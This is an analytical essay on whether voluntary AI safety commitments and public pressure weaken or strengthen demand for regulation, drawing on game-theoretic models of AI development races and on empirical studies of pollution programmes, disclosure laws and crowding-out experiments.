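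Pollution could lead people to join conservation groups, so the researchers used membership levels predicted from factors such as education and voting. This helps, but educated, environmentally minded states may have cleaner factories for other reasons, including managers and customers who care about pollution. The data fit the theory but don't show that firms were responding to the threat of a law.

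In 1987, the federal government started requiring factories to report their toxic releases. Maxwell and colleagues argue that publishing these reports made it easier for campaigners to organize and so increased the threat of further regulation. Safety disclosure could do the same for AI, since a campaigner with a list of incidents needs less time and expertise to make a case. Maxwell and colleagues also argue that competition law should let firms coordinate their voluntary efforts, because firms acting separately are tempted to leave the work to others. Allowing coordination would reduce the legal risk of joining the White House Accord.

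### Boycotts with and without an active regulator

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a contest in which campaigners can punish a firm directly with a boycott as well as ask the government for a law. Whether the boycott option helps campaigners depends on what the government would have done anyway.

If no regulator is active, a firm improves its conduct to prevent or end a boycott. Campaigners gain something they couldn't otherwise have had, and the firm is worse off. If a regulator is active, the firm improves its conduct to forestall regulation, and being able to settle the matter privately helps the firm and hurts the campaigners.

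The reversal makes sense if voluntary action gives a regulator a reason to wait. Suppose a law would cost a firm $100 million a year, and the firm can postpone it for a year by spending $40 million on voluntary measures. The firm saves $60 million, while campaigners get weaker protection that year. Egorov and Harstad find that self-regulation causes delays, though it also saves the government administrative costs.

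By this logic, a boycott such as QuitGPT would be most useful where lawmakers do not intend to act. If lawmakers are ready to act, campaigners might do better to insist on the law and treat sudden concessions from a developer with suspicion. Egorov and Harstad note that their predictions fit the fact that the United States has more activism and self-regulation, while Europe relies more on public regulation. This is weak support, since the two differ in many other ways.

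### A race between AI developers

A developer that slows down for safety also risks being overtaken by a rival. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this as a race between pairs of developers drawn from a population of 100. At safe speed the race takes 100 rounds, and the winner gets a prize of 10,000, or 100 per round. Safety precautions cost 1 per round. A developer that skips them saves this cost and, in the main example, moves 1.5 times as fast. But if an unsafe developer wins, a disaster may wipe out everything it gained.

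With a 60% chance of disaster, a developer's average payoff per round is roughly as follows, leaving out the small costs and earnings along the way:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

Two safe developers share the prize, getting 50 each. Two unsafe developers finish sooner, which would be worth 75 each, but they keep that payoff only 40% of the time, so they average 30 each. Each developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both were safe.

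For a speed advantage of s, this conflict between individual and collective interests arises when the chance of disaster lies between

1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the range is 33% to 78%. Above 78%, developers learn to be safe without any rule. Below 33%, they do better collectively if they all take the risk.

Han and colleagues compare two remedies in simulations where developers copy the most successful strategies. The first, an unconditional sanction that slows any unsafe developer, works in the middle range if it is strong enough. But it also slows developers when the risk is low, which the paper calls over-regulation. The second is a voluntary but binding commitment, in which two developers may agree to be safe and the sanction applies only to one that breaks the agreement. This produces more safety in the middle range than sanctions alone, especially when sanctions are costly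 to impose, and leaves developers free to take risks when the danger is low. The results are similar whether the other developer or an outside institution imposes the sanction.

Part of the reason is that most developers willing to commit also skip precautions if their rival won't sign. In the table above, a developer that refuses to sign faces an unsafe rival and gets 30, while one that signs gets 50. Anthropic's current policy on pausing has some of the same logic. (A version of the model in which these developers stay safe regardless gives similar safety results, so this can't be the whole explanation.)

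The pledges in the model are much stronger than the ones AI companies have signed. In the main example, a developer that breaks its pledge immediately slows from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5, whereas a company that breaks the White House Accord risks bad publicity.

The same payoffs suggest that subsidies would have to be very large. If a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, being safe yields an average payoff of 25 and being unsafe yields 45. Closing this gap would take a subsidy of about 20 per round, twenty times the direct cost of the precautions. Paying for a developer's safety tests doesn't help much if it is mainly worried about losing the race.

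The case against unconditional sanctions has a serious weakness: the model defines social welfare as the sum of the developers' payoffs, which leaves out harm to anyone else. With a 20% chance of disaster, the two developers do better if both are unsafe. But if a disaster also did outsiders harm worth more than two thirds of the prize, society would be better off with both developers safe. Sanctions that count as over-regulation in the model might then be sensible.

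### Paying private regulators to stay alert

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a similar race to study regulatory markets, in which AI companies must hire a private regulator licensed by the government. The model has 50 companies and 50 regulators. A regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection tools, which cost it 1 for each company it oversees. It has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company with these tools and no chance without them. Companies see the regulator's choice and then decide whether to be safe.

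The government can reward regulators in two ways. Under a "bounty incentive" it pays them only for catching unsafe companies. Under a "vigilant incentive" it pays them by default but takes the money back if they miss an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, and companies that are safe only when the regulator is good, a regulator earns:

| | Good tools | Poor tools |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty incentive | −1 | 0 |
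| Vigilant incentive | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because it pays regulators for catching misconduct, which good tools deter. Regulators then stop investing in those tools, and companies become unsafe again. The vigilant incentive rewards successful deterrence, so regulators gain from investing in good tools if the payment exceeds the extra cost. The payment would have to be higher if even poor tools caught some unsafe companies.

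Bova and colleagues test this across speed advantages from 1 to 5 and every probability of disaster. At the settings above, vigilant incentives improve welfare at middle levels of risk and reduce it slightly elsewhere. A detection rate of around 60% works best. If the payment is too large, regulators keep investing even where their work only slows companies down.

A government regulator with the same detection rate would make every company in the middle range safe, which the private market doesn't quite do. Bova and colleagues still prefer the market because a government regulator would also penalize companies for which taking risks is worthwhile in the model. But with a fourfold speed advantage, even a 50% chance of disaster is worth taking in the model, at least until harm to outsiders is counted. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that if this harm is large enough, over-regulation is no longer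 an important concern. The market's main advantage over direct regulation would then largely disappear.

Vigilant incentives also require someone to discover what the private regulator missed. The government would need its own experts, and whistleblowers and journalists could help. Public scrutiny would strengthen the financial incentive, because an auditor that overlooked a serious problem would be more likely to lose its fee. The White House Accord has no such arrangement for the auditors its signatories hire.

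### What the firm and the government need to know

A firm can calculate its $30 million limit only if it knows that the law has a 30% chance of passing. A company that puts the chance at 10% will offer no more than $10 million, however serious lawmakers are. Companies can also reduce the chance by lobbying. If $5 million of lobbying would cut it from 30% to 20%, the firm would save an expected $10 million, which could be a better investment than safety. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models environmental and industry lobbies competing over the chance of a law, and finds that an agreement that benefits society still emerges. The agreement may be much weaker if one lobby has far more money than the other.

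The government must also be able to tell whether the firm kept its promise. Suppose a firm promises to spend $30 million on safety, and the government would respond to a broken promise by reviving the threat of a law that would cost the firm the same amount. If the government has only a 40% chance of noticing, breaking the promise would cost the firm 0.4 × $30 million = $12 million on average, so it would keep only a promise that cost less. If mandatory disclosure raised the chance of detection to 80%, that limit would double to $24 million. A disclosure law can therefore make voluntary promises about other aspects of safety more credible.

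*Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) studies voluntary agreements that nobody can fully enforce. Fleckinger and Glachant note that under this more realistic assumption, an agreement emerges only in some cases, whereas in their own model an agreement always emerges.

The assumption about cost may be the hardest to defend for AI. The basic model treats the cost of a safety measure as fixed for each firm, but it depends on what rivals do. Suppose two months of extra testing costs a developer $10 million in salaries and computing power, plus $40 million in business lost to competitors that release their models sooner. If a law makes every developer wait two months, the developer loses only the $10 million. It would therefore not do the extra testing voluntarily, even if the law were certain to pass, and might prefer the law to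 a voluntary agreement that its rivals could decline.

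## How firms in other industries responded to pressure

In theory, a rule could make firms either more or less responsive to public pressure. Researchers have mostly studied this question through pollution, because they can measure what a factory releases and people have complained about factories for decades. An ideal study would randomly vary both the rule and the pressure, then measure the harm. No study described here does all three, but several do one or two well.

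### A voluntary programme for toxic chemicals

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited the 509 companies that released the most of 17 toxic chemicals to join the voluntary 33/50 programme. It aimed to cut total releases from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that the EPA eventually invited 10,167 firms and 1,294 joined. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* notes that firms were free to renege on their pledges, and that the EPA offered them public recognition and special awards for taking part.

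Participants' releases fell by 59% between 1990 and 1996, while non-participants' fell by 43%. The firms that joined may have been planning bigger cuts anyway, so joining may not explain the difference.

*Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement* (Zhang and Khanna, 2020) offers an explanation for the pattern mentioned in the first section, where large polluters cut their emissions after joining while some small ones polluted more. Joining made any firm look greener, so regulators and campaigners had less reason to pressure it. But joining was also a public promise, and campaigners could accuse a firm of greenwashing (pretending to be greener than it is) if its emissions stayed high. This risk was much greater for large polluters.

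To test this, they used 39,201 annual observations from 11 industries, covering 8,670 plants, including 936 that joined. The emissions level that best separated the two groups was about 81,000 pounds a year for plants that joined in 1991. The table shows how joining changed a plant's emissions, compared with what they estimate it would have emitted otherwise.

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
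|---|---|---|
| Plants that joined in 1991 | 55% lower | 113% higher |
| Plants that joined at any time | 62% lower | 17% lower |

Suppose that, without joining, a large plant would have emitted 200,000 pounds and a small one 20,000. The 1991 results imply that joining would lower the large plant's emissions by 111,000 pounds, to about 89,000, and raise the small plant's by 23,000, to about 43,000. Nearly five small plants would have to join to offset the reduction from one large plant. The small plant's emissions may still have fallen from one year to the next, because the increase is measured against a plant that didn't join and came under more pressure as a result.

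If large polluters did face more public scrutiny, then joining improved conduct most where pressure was greatest, which suggests a positive d in the first section's equation. But Zhang and Khanna infer scrutiny from the size of emissions, and large plants may also have had cheaper ways to cut emissions, or more engineers to find them. The public may not have been watching closely, either. Innes and Sam found little evidence that participants got much public recognition, and they note that even a researcher needed some effort to obtain the list of participants.

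The statistical method is also open to doubt. Because joiners differ from non-joiners, Zhang and Khanna use each plant's predicted chance of joining, based partly on whether the EPA had invited its parent company in the first wave. This works only if the companies in the first wave had no other reason to cut emissions, but they were the largest polluters and may have had one. The finding that small plants polluted more rests mainly on the 396 plants that joined in 1991. For those that joined in 1992, the threshold could be anywhere from about 1,100 pounds to almost 1.5 million.

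### Fewer inspections for volunteers

The EPA said that joining 33/50 would give firms no relief from normal enforcement. Innes and Sam checked this against records for 319 manufacturing companies and 1,257 of their facilities from 1989 to 1995. By 1995, joining had reduced a facility's inspections by 26% to 37%, depending on the statistical model, and the chance of an enforcement action by 44%. Companies seem to have expected some relief, because those that had recently faced an enforcement action were about 12 percentage points more likely to join.

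Innes and Sam estimate that joining the programme also cut companies' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. Inspections became less frequent over the same period, so tougher inspections can't explain the fall. But the companies may have cut their emissions in exchange for gentler treatment, in which case they were responding more to an unofficial reward than to public opinion.

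Public pressure mattered too, though its effect is hard to isolate. Companies with plants in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, an environmental group, were more likely to join. They also polluted less, with releases roughly 0.3% lower for every 1% more members. But plants in those states also faced more enforcement actions, perhaps because members reported violations or lobbied officials. Companies were somewhat more likely to join if activists were boycotting others in their industry, even though no company in the sample was being boycotted. Selling directly to consumers made no clear difference, so there was little sign that companies joined to attract green customers.

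Researchers still disagree about how much 33/50 achieved on average:

| Study | Effect of joining on emissions |
|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon (1999) | Less than 19% lower |
| Innes and Sam | Lower by over 45% of the 1990 level |
| Bi and Khanna (2012) | About 17% to 21% lower at plants |
| Vidovic and Khanna | No clear effect |
| Zhang and Khanna, 2020 draft | 25% to 43% lower |

The figures for Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA’s Voluntary 33/50 Program*, come from coefficients that Zhang and Khanna quote. The same researchers found no effect for whole firms. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe most American government programmes of this kind as having no explicit reward or penalty, which is compatible with the unstated reward that Innes and Sam found. Penn State's account of the final version of Zhang and Khanna's paper reports no large average difference between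 participants and non-participants, so their average result seems to have changed between drafts.

The disagreement may arise partly because non-participants learn from participants. If a company that joins finds a cleaner solvent and its competitors copy it, emissions fall in both groups, and comparing participants with non-participants makes the programme look ineffective. The estimated average effect also depends on how many large polluters a researcher includes.

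### The chemical industry regulates itself

The American chemical industry started its own programme, Responsible Care, in 1989. Lenox writes that it was a response to the industry's poor public image, which had suffered from the 1984 gas disaster in Bhopal, India. Members promised to follow codes for managing environmental and safety risks.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested two views of this arrangement. Supporters thought membership would spread better habits through the industry, while critics thought companies would join for the reputation and do little. The results favoured the critics, and King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, even when a powerful industry body is behind it.

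Zhang and Khanna report one suggested explanation, that companies outside the programme faced much more public pressure to cut emissions than members did. If so, membership shielded companies from that pressure, and d was negative. Alternatively, because membership wasn't random, companies with worse prospects for improvement may have chosen to join.

Although Lenox criticised Responsible Care, he told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the chemical industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. The industry responded to his criticism by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

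It is unclear whether outside checks solved the problem. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that the more successful programmes often use third parties, and that they discipline members through pressure groups or the threat of government regulation. But Zhang and Khanna cite a 2019 study by Vidovic and others, which found that Responsible Care remained ineffective after introducing third-party certification, and that certification may even have increased members' emissions. One possible reason is that a certifier can confirm that a company has a proper management system without checking how much its factories emit.

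### Publishing what factories release

Both programmes relied on a mandatory federal reporting rule from 1987, whose results are published as the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). When 33/50 began, the rule covered about 320 chemicals and firms with 10 or more employees. It doesn't limit what a factory may release.

The 33/50 studies describe a voluntary programme in an industry that already had mandatory disclosure. Campaigners could check a company's promise against its TRI reports. Without those reports, a large polluter would have had less reason to worry about accusations of greenwashing. The results are therefore little evidence of how a pledge would work if companies could keep the relevant facts secret.

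It's harder to tell what the TRI did by itself. Reported releases of the 17 chemicals in 33/50 fell a great deal from 1987 onwards, even among companies that ignored the programme, but factories' reports began with the law, so there are no comparable earlier figures. It's also hard to separate the effect of publicity from that of enforcement, because inspectors can read the reports too. Innes and Sam cite research by Decker, who found that government inspections responded to reductions in reported releases.

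### What happened to the water near fracking wells

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, pumps water and chemicals into rock at high pressure to release oil or gas. Several American states began requiring companies to disclose the chemicals they used in each new well. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon could study these rules more convincingly than anyone could study the TRI, because they had water quality measurements from both before and after the rules.

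The fracking study Leuz describes combined 325,351 surface water measurements with data on 154,324 wells in 16 states from 2006 to 2019. The researchers looked for salts that fracking brings to the surface and that don't biodegrade. After disclosure became mandatory, concentrations of these salts fell by between 4.4% for strontium and 17.8% for chloride. Companies drilled about 5% fewer new wells, but this accounted for only about 14% of the improvement. The rest seems to have come from wells using fewer hazardous chemicals and having fewer spills.

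The researchers made two comparisons to rule out other explanations. If states had become stricter about water pollution in general, other pollutants should have fallen too, but they didn't show the same change. If states had cracked down on the whole oil and gas industry, water near conventional wells, which the disclosure rules didn't cover, should also have improved, but it didn't improve significantly.

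They then compared places with different amounts of public pressure. Salt concentrations fell more in areas with more local environmental groups and in counties with more local newspapers. The improvement was also larger where other measures of pressure were higher, including news coverage of fracking, Google searches about it and the number of local groups opposed to it. This is the most direct evidence in this section for a positive d, and it concerns the harm itself rather than what companies wrote about it.

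Even so, a county with several newspapers may be richer than one with none, or have officials who take pollution more seriously. If inspectors concentrated on fracking wells after the rules came in, water would also have improved near those wells and not near conventional ones. The comparisons therefore rule out a general crackdown much better than they rule out one focused on fracking wells.

### Companies that hid more under pressure

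Another study of fracking, which its researcher summarizes for Bocconi University, found that publicly traded and privately held companies responded differently. It covers more than five million chemical ingredients in over 170,000 wells across 20 states. Publicly traded companies responded to regulation by using fewer toxic chemicals and making fewer trade secret claims, which let a company withhold an ingredient's identity. Privately held companies tended to make more of these claims as public pressure rose, especially when they feared further regulation.

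The researcher tested this using the 2016 presidential election, because Donald Trump's victory made tougher environmental rules less likely for reasons unrelated to any particular well. After the election, private companies reported more of the toxic chemicals they used and claimed fewer trade secrets, while listed companies changed little.

Someone reading only the disclosures might have thought that private companies had become dirtier after the election, when they may only have become more honest. A company can also appear to have cleaned up if it hides its worst chemicals by labeling them trade secrets. Bonetti and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring the water itself.

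### Safety records in financial reports

Since 2010, American law has required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, to include their mines' safety records in those reports. Christensen and co-authors studied the law's effect on injuries, in what is probably the neatest attempt to isolate the effect of publicity. The records were already public on the mine safety regulator's website, so inspectors gained no new information, but the law put the records in a document that investors read.

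One study compared mines whose owners file with the SEC, and so had a new disclosure duty, with mines whose owners don't. All the mines had the same safety rules and inspectors. Injuries, safety citations and labour productivity fell at the mines with the new duty relative to the others, which suggests that the companies worked more carefully instead of just reporting fewer accidents.

The timing weakens this evidence, because the disclosure duty came a few months after an explosion killed 29 miners at a listed company's mine in West Virginia. Investors, unions and inspectors might have pushed listed companies harder after the explosion even if nothing had changed in the companies' financial reports.

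### An experiment with public complaints

Unlike the studies above, *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment across China that controlled how much pressure companies faced.

The Chinese government monitors emissions every hour at 24,620 major plants, which produce more than three quarters of the country's industrial emissions, and publishes the results online. About a third of the plants broke their legal limits in 2019. Researchers randomly assigned each plant to a group, then checked for violations every day for eight months. When plants in some groups broke a limit, volunteers complained privately to the regulator or the company. For plants in another group, they complained publicly on Weibo, a social media platform similar to Twitter. The volunteers did not complain about plants in a control group.

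Public complaints reduced later violations by more than 60% compared with the control group. Average concentrations of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions fell by 12.2%, and a standard measure of water pollution fell by 3.7%. Private complaints with nearly the same wording had much smaller effects. Since the regulator learned the same facts either way, the difference must come from other people being able to see the complaint.

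The researchers then added 10 "likes" and "shares" to randomly chosen posts, which would otherwise have received fewer than one on average. Regulators became 40% more likely to reply and nearly 65% more likely to investigate the plant in person. So publicity worked at least partly by getting officials to enforce the law. If much of its effect comes from this, trying to separate publicity from enforcement may be the wrong aim.

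The researchers also tested whether dealing with the complaints led officials to neglect other plants. They assigned 95% of plants to receive complaints in some cities and only 70% in others. Plants without complaints did no worse in the cities with more complaints, and sulphur dioxide in the air was about 3.5% lower in those cities, though that estimate is less certain.

Every plant in the experiment had to obey the limits, so the results show the effect of pressure with a law in force (b + d in the equation), but not d alone. Officials can investigate a violation only if there is a law to violate, so the part of the effect that came from enforcement counts towards a positive d. A rule could weaken pressure in other ways, but here the combined effect was large.

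The result may depend on China's political system, where local officials worry about unrest and about their superiors noticing it. Pressure from investors had a smaller effect in a similar experiment. *Do firms respond to calls for environmental improvements made by retail investors?* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2024, preliminary draft) reports that volunteers posting requests on investor websites reduced later pollution violations by 4.2%. The effect was largest when the volunteers also publicized the request on social media.

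### Subsidies and newspaper coverage

Almost nobody has tested whether subsidies change the effect of pressure. The closest study is Wang (2020), *Public Attention, Government Subsidies and Corporate Environmental Disclosure*, which covers 381 listed Chinese companies in heavily polluting industries from 2016 to 2018. Wang counted reports about each company in 16 newspapers, added up its environmental subsidies and scored its environmental disclosures. The statistical model includes news coverage multiplied by subsidies, which has the same form as the pressure × rule term.

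Both news and subsidies went with more disclosure, but the combined term was negative. For a company with average subsidies, each unit of news coverage added 0.0247 to the score. For one whose subsidies were a standard deviation above average, the increase was

0.0247 − 0.0026 = 0.0221

That weakens the pressure effect by about a tenth. A company would need subsidies more than nine standard deviations above average before news coverage stopped having any effect, so this d is negative but small.

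The weaker effect of news coverage among subsidized companies may not be real. The disclosure score gives credit for mentioning government grants and tax reductions, so a subsidized company can score higher without revealing anything about its pollution. Wang's measure of news also combines praise and criticism. When Wang separated them, positive reports were associated with more disclosure and negative ones with less, so the weaker effect might be a weaker response to praise. The published statistics also contain mistakes. For example, the number of positive reports ranges from 0 to 59, but the paper gives its standard deviation as about 93, which is impossible.

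A deeper problem is that governments don't hand out subsidies at random. Imagine that state-owned companies always score 12 for disclosure, while private ones score 4 when newspapers ignore them and 8 when newspapers cover them. If the government subsidizes only the state-owned companies, the data look like this:

| | Little coverage | Much coverage | Effect of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsubsidized (private) | 4 | 8 | 4 |
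| Subsidized (state-owned) | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Subsidies appear to eliminate the effect of public attention (d = −4), even though they haven't changed anyone's behaviour. Wang adjusts for state-owned companies' higher average disclosure, but not for the possibility that they respond differently to newspapers. Companies also apply for subsidies, and those that prepare good applications may also prepare good environmental reports.

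### Commands, market incentives and a new law

Laws aren't random either, but they sometimes take effect at the same time for companies that differ in other ways. Wang, Liu and Chen (2026) used China's 2015 Environmental Protection Law to study listed companies from 2011 to 2018. Heavy polluters disclosed better information after the law, and the improvement was larger among companies that depended more on lenders, institutional investors and suppliers. Legal pressure and pressure from these groups together produced a much greater response than either did alone, so d is positive for disclosure.

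Companies with political connections didn't disclose more, and they didn't receive more penalties either, so they apparently had little to fear from the law. Other companies that disclosed poorly got less credit from banks and suppliers. However, China had declared a "war on pollution" in 2014 and introduced several other policies around the same time, including new ways for citizens to complain. Some of the change may have come from these other measures.

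*Public Pressure, Environmental Policy Uncertainty, and Enterprises’ Environmental Information Disclosure* (2022), which covers 456 Chinese companies, treats government regulation as one kind of public pressure, alongside the media and institutional investors. That definition is reasonable for studying what makes companies disclose, but a study that uses it can't show whether regulation changes how companies respond to the public.

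Studies that compare types of rule usually don't test the interaction. *The nonlinear impact of heterogeneous environmental regulations on corporate carbon emissions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined listed Chinese manufacturers from 2015 to 2022. It compared command-and-control rules, which set standards and punish violations, with market incentives such as pollution taxes and emissions trading. Under both, emissions first rose as regulation became stronger, then fell. Emissions fell as public participation increased, but rose once participation was high.

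This makes simple comparisons unreliable. Suppose, as an invented example, that regulation of strength x changes emissions by 6x − x². Moving from 1 to 2 raises emissions by 3 units, while moving from 4 to 5 lowers them by 3. Researchers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether regulation works, depending on whether they studied only lightly or only strictly regulated companies. Li and colleagues suggest that companies spend heavily on compliance at first, at the expense of innovation, and become cleaner once they develop better technology. But regions may also have introduced strict rules because their industries were changing.

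### Disclosing more and doing less harm

Many of the Chinese studies measure only disclosure. In the 2022 study of 456 companies, a company scores two points on a topic for giving both words and numbers, one for giving only words, and none for saying nothing. A company that describes and quantifies an increase in its pollution would therefore get two points.

Better disclosure is useful if somebody acts on it, but regulation can improve disclosure without reducing pollution, or the reverse. *Effect of market-based regulations on corporate carbon disclosure and carbon performance* (2024) studied the world's 500 largest companies over five years and found that market-based rules improved their carbon performance but had no significant effect on their disclosure. This makes sense, because a company that pays for each tonne of carbon saves money by emitting less, whether or not it reports the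 reduction. A carbon tax may therefore work well where the public isn't paying attention, but it won't give the public much information to act on.

The private fracking companies show the opposite danger, since their disclosures partly reflected their fears. Studies of water, emissions and injuries therefore deserve more weight than studies that score companies' reports.

### Whether rules strengthen the pressure effect

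The table lists the studies that provide evidence on d. "Stronger" means companies seem to respond more to pressure when the instrument is in place.

| Study | Instrument | What it measures | Pressure effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Khanna | Voluntary programme | Emissions | Stronger for large polluters | Infers pressure from emissions |
| King and Lenox | Industry self-regulation | Environmental improvement | Possibly weaker | Companies chose to join |
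| Leuz | Mandatory disclosure | Water quality | Stronger | High-pressure areas differ in other ways |
| Bocconi University | Mandatory disclosure | Chemicals and secrecy | Weaker for private companies | Disclosures may be incomplete |
| Buntaine and colleagues | Legal limits and public monitoring | Violations and emissions | Probably stronger | No plants without a rule |
| Wang and colleagues | Environmental law | Disclosure | Stronger | Other policies at the same time |
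| Wang | Subsidies | Disclosure | Slightly weaker | Subsidies aren't random |

Adding up the signs would be misleading, partly because they can depend on the units. Suppose public pressure cuts a factory's emissions from 100 tonnes to 80 when there is no rule. With a rule, emissions start at 50 tonnes and pressure cuts them to 35. The rule makes the cut from pressure larger in percentage terms (30% instead of 20%), so d is positive, but smaller in tonnes (15 instead of 20), so d is negative. The fracking study and the 33/50 studies report percentages, but someone who cares about total harm would also want to know the tonnes.

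With that reservation, d is probably positive for mandatory disclosure. The fracking study measures actual harm and finds larger improvements where the public was better organized, and the Chinese experiment suggests this may be because publicity gets officials to enforce rules they had been neglecting. For voluntary programmes, d seems to be positive when a pledge exposes a company to criticism it can't easily dodge, and negative when membership protects it from criticism. The evidence on subsidies points to a slightly negative d, but it comes from one weak study and could easily be wrong.

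Private fracking companies are the main exception to the pattern for mandatory disclosure. The law let them withhold trade secrets, and they used this exemption more as pressure grew. The same disclosure rule can therefore have a positive d for publicly traded companies and a negative d for private ones, especially if it lets the private ones easily hide what the public would most want to know.

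## Whether voluntary action weakens demand for a law

Companies respond to public pressure, but their voluntary efforts may also reduce public demand for a law. Researchers have tested this by randomly assigning some participants to read about such efforts, then asking all participants how much they want the government to intervene.

### Small promises by a whole industry

Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran the best-known experiments, in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They tested voters, activists and government officials, who can all help bring about a law. Voters answered questions about six environmental issues. One was a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, according to Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. Another was a ban on neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees.

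Fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced support for much stricter regulation among all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. An industry can therefore weaken demand for a law with a programme that requires little of its members, provided enough of them join.

Suppose ten factories each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant. Total emissions fall by 150 tonnes if three factories halve theirs, but by only 50 if all ten cut theirs by 5%. If people care mainly about how many companies take part, the 5% cut will reassure them more, even though it removes only a third as much pollution. Getting every company to take part is also easier with six AI companies than with thousands of factories.

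The results for activists and officials may matter more than those for voters, because activists run the campaigns and officials draft the rules. The later experiments described below surveyed only the general public, so they don't test the results for either group.

### Promises people believe

For *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021), Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer surveyed 1,564 people while Switzerland was preparing for a referendum on how its companies should behave abroad, where Swiss law mostly doesn't reach them. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Information about companies' self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

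The proposal later won a majority of the national vote but failed because it didn't carry enough cantons, as Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) note in *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*. When a law must pass a threshold like this, a small fall in support could decide the result.

What companies promise also seems to affect how important Americans think state intervention is. Amengual and Bartley (2022), in *Global Markets, Corporate Assurances, and the Legitimacy of State Intervention*, studied attitudes to labour abuses and environmental damage in global supply chains. According to the American Sociological Association's *Exploitation, Corporate Responsibility, or State Regulation?* (2022), they showed 4,489 adults randomly assembled scenarios, each with a product, a problem, a statement from campaigners and a statement from companies. People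 thought state intervention was less important when companies gave concrete assurances that reforms were under way. Messages about ethics, charity and community had no such effect.

Support for intervention fell across the political spectrum. Campaigners' messages worked less consistently, and none worked on conservatives. Amengual and Bartley suggest that people may accept a company's assurance without trusting the company, because they want somebody to deal with a distant problem and the company looks well placed to do it.

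Voluntary action may also weaken demand for enforcing existing laws. NRP 73's *Engaging in voluntary environmental action can be rewarding for firms* (2020) surveyed 6,726 people in Germany and the United States. The more ambitious a company's voluntary environmental commitments, and the better its record, the more people supported rewarding it with public contracts, tax breaks and lenient enforcement. American factories that joined the 33/50 programme got fewer inspections, and the public may not have objected.

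### Accusing companies of greenwashing

If a company's promise proves empty, the people it reassured might demand a law again. Kolcava (2022) tested this on 2,112 Swiss citizens in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*. Some read about voluntary efforts by retailers to reduce plastic waste or by car importers to sell more electric cars. Others read the same text followed by a magazine-style article accusing the companies of exaggerating. A placebo group read about parliamentary procedure.

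The accusation clearly changed people's opinion of the companies but had little effect on what they wanted the government to do. People who read it rated the voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than the placebo group did, or about 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Their support for mandatory reporting was 0.16 points higher than that of people who had read only about the voluntary efforts, or less than 3 points out of 100, and this difference was statistically weak. Their support for a law directly restricting the products didn't change significantly.

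The averages combine groups that responded differently. People on the left and those who cared most about the environment became less supportive of regulation after reading about voluntary efforts, and reading the accusation didn't raise their support above the placebo group's. People on the right tended to become more supportive, especially after reading the accusation. Kolcava didn't randomly assign political views, so the cause of this difference is uncertain.

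Many people already strongly supported restricting disposable products, which left little room for support to rise. The experiment also measured only the immediate response to a single article. A campaign that repeated the accusation for a year might do more. Kolcava recommends organized campaigns and petitions over waiting for public opinion to shift by itself.

### Coca-Cola's bottles and Walmart's bees

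The main evidence against crowding out comes from two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans, which Kim, Macey and Underhill summarize in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, a common label for companies' voluntary efforts on such issues. The experiments used real companies' promises and asked about laws that legislators were considering or had passed.

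In the first experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges to reduce plastic waste. The researchers also varied whether participants learned that the company supported or opposed a bill requiring refundable deposits on bottles. The pledges improved Coca-Cola's image, but they had no significant effect on support for the bill and did not make the company more persuasive when it took a position.

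The second experiment was designed to make opinions as easy to change as possible. It covered neonicotinoids, which few people have strong views about and for which Malhotra and colleagues had found the most crowding out. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to protect bees, with an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth. They then considered a full ban, a ban on lawn and garden use, and a labelling requirement.

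Support for regulation rose slightly among people who had read about Walmart. They were about 3 points out of 100 more supportive than people who hadn't, and about 5 points more supportive than they had been before reading.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test of industry-wide action. They found no significant effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had absorbed the information, support fell by less than 2 points, a marginally significant result.

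### Already being fixed, or feasible to require

Participants in the Walmart experiment seem to have drawn two conclusions that pulled in opposite directions. They thought the problem was already being fixed, which went with less support for a law. They also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which went with more support, presumably because a law that a big company won't fight looks more feasible. Roughly,

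change in support = (increase in "a law is feasible" × its weight) − (increase in "already being fixed" × its weight)

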